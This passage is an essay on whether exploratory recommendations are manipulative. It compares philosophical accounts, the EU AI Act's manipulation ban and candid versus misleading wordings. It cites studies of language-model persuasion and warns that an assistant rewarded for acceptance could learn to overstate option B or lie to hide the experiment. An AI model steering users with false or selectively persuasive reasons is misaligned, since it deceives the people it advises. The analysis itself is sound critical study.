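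Manipulation is also hard to judge in software because most definitions of it refer to somebody's intentions. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, propose that a system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. The operator's intention is fairly clear when exploration is deliberate, so this definition is more useful for systems that learn to steer people in ways nobody planned.

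The table compares the accounts. For Noggle, it uses the stricter norm that beliefs should be true.

| Is it manipulative or deceptive? | Understood policy | Unread policy | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if the rule is hard to find | Yes |
| Sunstein | Slightly at most | Yes, to some degree | Yes |
| Noggle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Klenk | No, if the operator cares whether users understand | Yes, if it doesn't care | Yes |
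| Sobel (deception) | Yes | Yes | Yes, and a lie |
| Carroll and colleagues | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

The false claim is manipulative under all the accounts, and the policy the user hasn't read is manipulative under most. The accounts differ over the policy the user understands, mainly because some depend on whether the user can reason well with the information they have been given, while others depend on whether the operator steers the user away from what the operator has evidence for.

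### The defence from correct beliefs

The best defence of exploration is that a user who knows the policy isn't fooled. In Ngo and colleagues' model, every user knows the full policy. In the running example, a user who is recommended B concludes that A is worth 0.5 on average. This is correct across all such recommendations, and the user does no worse on average by following them. The policy also doesn't exploit weak reasoning, since it would work on someone who reasoned perfectly.

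This is a good answer to the charge that exploration must involve tricking people, but only part of it holds for users who don't know the policy. Someone who assumes that every recommendation is sincere will think A must be worth 0.3 and expect to gain 0.2 by taking B. That belief is wrong, because the actual average gain is zero. The user still does no worse on average than with A, since the results don't depend on what the user knows. An operator that explores only as much as informed users would accept therefore protects uninformed users from an average loss but leaves them with false beliefs.

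That protection depends on the operator's restraint. If nobody reads the policy, the operator could send the second user to B every time. Users would then lose 0.1 on average while still expecting to gain 0.2, and they couldn't detect this from a single visit.

The defence is also weaker against the complaint that the system had better information at the time. Its averages include cases where A is worth 0.3, but the system had enough information to rule those out here. If a doctor had a test result showing that the usual drug works very well for a patient, but recommended an untested one to learn more about it, the patient would hardly be satisfied to hear that the doctor's recommendations are right on average. Like the fiduciary complaint, this one concerns what the adviser did with information about the particular case.

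People often accept that others will withhold information from them. Poker players hide their cards, and nobody calls that manipulation, because the players know they are opponents. Sunstein argues that such roles matter, and that people are less entitled to complain about an advert because everyone knows its purpose is to sell. A recommender usually presents itself as an adviser, so its users can reasonably expect more candour. Withholding information from them is easiest to defend if the operator has made clear that its recommendations also serve other users.

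A recommender can't avoid influencing people, because it has to put something first, but that doesn't justify every way it might influence them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to answer a similar defence of nudges. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car, where he can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival candidate out of the door.

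### Whether a good purpose settles the matter

With a thousand later users, one trial of B has an expected benefit of 50 and leaves the explorer 0.4 worse off. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, Sunstein separates three questions: what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it is justified anyway. The benefit of 50 bears only on the third. It might justify manipulating the explorer, but an operator can't use it to show that the steering isn't manipulative.

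The usual case for justified manipulation also fits exploration poorly. Sunstein allows that manipulation may be acceptable on welfare grounds when the manipulator is well informed and cares about the person's interests, as when someone helps a smoker to quit. The recommender is well informed about A, perhaps better than the user could ever be, but it uses that information against this user's interests to benefit other people. Sunstein also argues that majority approval is no defence, since the objection comes from the individuals who don't want to be manipulated. A vote by the thousand later users would therefore not answer the explorer's complaint, though the explorer's own consent could.

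He asks why a well-meaning manipulator doesn't simply persuade people openly. With exploration, the reason is that a self-interested user would refuse. This is a practical reason for secrecy, but it also confirms that the operator expects the user to object. It seems tolerable when users know the policy and risk only an evening's entertainment, but poor when a bad result could do lasting harm.

### When the purpose is profit

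Suppose the operator recommends B because the seller pays a commission. If it uses the same coin as before, the second user draws the same conclusions and has the same expected result. The defence from correct beliefs therefore applies equally to paid steering and exploration. Most people would judge the two very differently, so the defence establishes little by itself.

Sunstein thinks the ethical objection to manipulation is stronger when the manipulator acts out of self-interest and succeeds in bypassing people's judgement. An operator that earns a commission is more likely to act out of self-interest, and has a reason to try to bypass users' judgement. Klenk's test is instead whether the operator is careless about users' reasons, which can be true of an operator trying to help humanity and false of one making money.

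Profit also changes what an honest disclosure must contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the hidden-influence view, defended by Radim Belohrad, in which an influence is manipulative if the influencer hides the intention behind it. A notice that some recommendations test new options would be literally true but misleading if the operator chose those options for their commissions, because users would think they were helping other customers when they were mainly helping the company.

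### When an assistant gives reasons

Hidden persuasion is hard to combine with answering users' questions honestly. A conversational assistant usually explains its recommendations, and the user can ask it what is wrong with A. If A is worth 0.3, the assistant can say that earlier users were disappointed. If A is worth 0.9, a truthful answer ends the exploration. An evasive answer also reveals the experiment if the assistant speaks openly whenever A is bad. To keep exploring in secret, the assistant must either lie or refuse to discuss A's results with anyone, whatever they were. Clinical trials normally keep interim results from patients and their doctors, but a similar rule would make a shopping assistant much less useful.

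The assistant could instead give reasons that are true whatever A is worth, such as that B is close by and serves the user's favourite food. A perfectly rational user who already knew these facts would learn nothing from them. Real users may still find them convincing, especially if they think these facts are why the assistant recommended B. They would then accept the recommendation more often than the policy alone could justify.

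Experiments suggest that language models are good at this kind of persuasion. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or the model. When the model had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where the two differed in persuasiveness.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger study in which 19 models discussed political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalization mattered less than how developers trained and instructed the models. Training for persuasion increased a model's persuasive effect by up to 51%, and different instructions increased it by up to 27%. The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that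 made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Both studies were about public issues, where people may hold firmer views than they do about restaurants, and neither shows how often commercial assistants steer users. They suggest that an operator shouldn't reward an assistant simply for getting people to accept exploratory recommendations, because the assistant could learn to make B sound better than the evidence supports, even if nobody asked it to. In his American Academy of Sciences and Letters interview, Sunstein raises a related worry about algorithms that detect each person's weaknesses and exploit them to sell things. He thinks disclosure and social norms may be the right response in some cases and the law in others.

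### The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. For the ban to apply, all of these conditions must hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
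- This causes people to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company can break the rule without intending harm, since the effect is enough. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that common and legitimate commercial practices aren't manipulative in themselves if they comply with other laws.

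The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. They cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Whether the harm is significant depends on factors such as its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is lasting or reversible.

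Ordinary exploration almost certainly falls outside the ban because it doesn't meet the harm condition. A dull film or a slow route isn't significant harm, even if the system used a false claim to get the user to accept it. An operator that explores openly could also argue that its technique isn't deceptive, although it sometimes is under Sobel's definition.

The ban could apply if an operator made false claims to test a risky loan or an unproven health product. In the earlier example where B's bad outcome is an injury worth −20, telling users that B is the best choice for them might well meet every condition. The ban is harder to apply to large numbers of small losses. The guidelines take cumulative effects and scale into account, but a regulator seems unlikely to add up a million minor disappointments.

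A misleading recommendation can still be unlawful even if this ban doesn't cover it. EU law on unfair commercial practices forbids traders from deceiving consumers in ways likely to change what they buy, whether or not the deception causes significant harm. A shop that falsely tells a customer B is the best choice for them probably faces a more serious risk under that law than under the ban.

### Wording an exploratory recommendation

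An operator has some choice about how much to tell the user when recommending B. The wordings below run from misleading to candid. The middle column assumes that A is worth 0.9.

| Wording | Accuracy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "B is the best choice for you." | False on the system's evidence | Manipulative on every account, and a lie |
| "We recommend B because it serves your favourite food." | The food is right, but it isn't the reason | A lie about the reason, and manipulative on most accounts |
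| "Try B." | No explicit claim, but most users will assume it is sincere | Depends on whether users know the policy |
| "Try B. It's new, and we don't know yet how good it is." | True, but silent about A | Better on every account, though still deceptive in Sobel's sense |
| "Try B. It's new, and one in three people who see this are testing it for others." | True, and tells the user how much to trust it | Not manipulative for most accounts; still deceptive for Sobel |
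| "A is probably better for you. B is untested, and trying it would help other users." | True and complete | Not manipulative on any account |

In theory, the operator loses nothing by telling the second user that B is new. B is untested whatever A is worth, so the user learns nothing about A from the statement. It also corrects a likely misunderstanding, since real users may assume that a platform recommends only what others have liked. An operator that says only "Try B" therefore has little excuse for not mentioning that B is new.

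Users' beliefs about the proportion of tests also matter. A user who thinks only one in ten recommendations for B is a test expects to gain 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.14 by accepting. The correct figure is one in three, which makes the expected gain zero. A notice that says only "some recommendations are tests" could leave this mistake uncorrected. On Klenk's account, giving the exact figure is better, because it shows that the operator cares whether users have a reason to accept.

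A self-interested user who saw the fully candid wording would refuse B unless the operator paid them to try it, although some people might accept out of curiosity or to help others. The other wordings can be compared in a separate experiment. If the operator explores slightly less than the theory allows, adding the exact proportion of exploratory recommendations shouldn't put off users who already understood the policy. A sharp fall in acceptance would suggest that many users had thought the recommendation was more sincere than it was.
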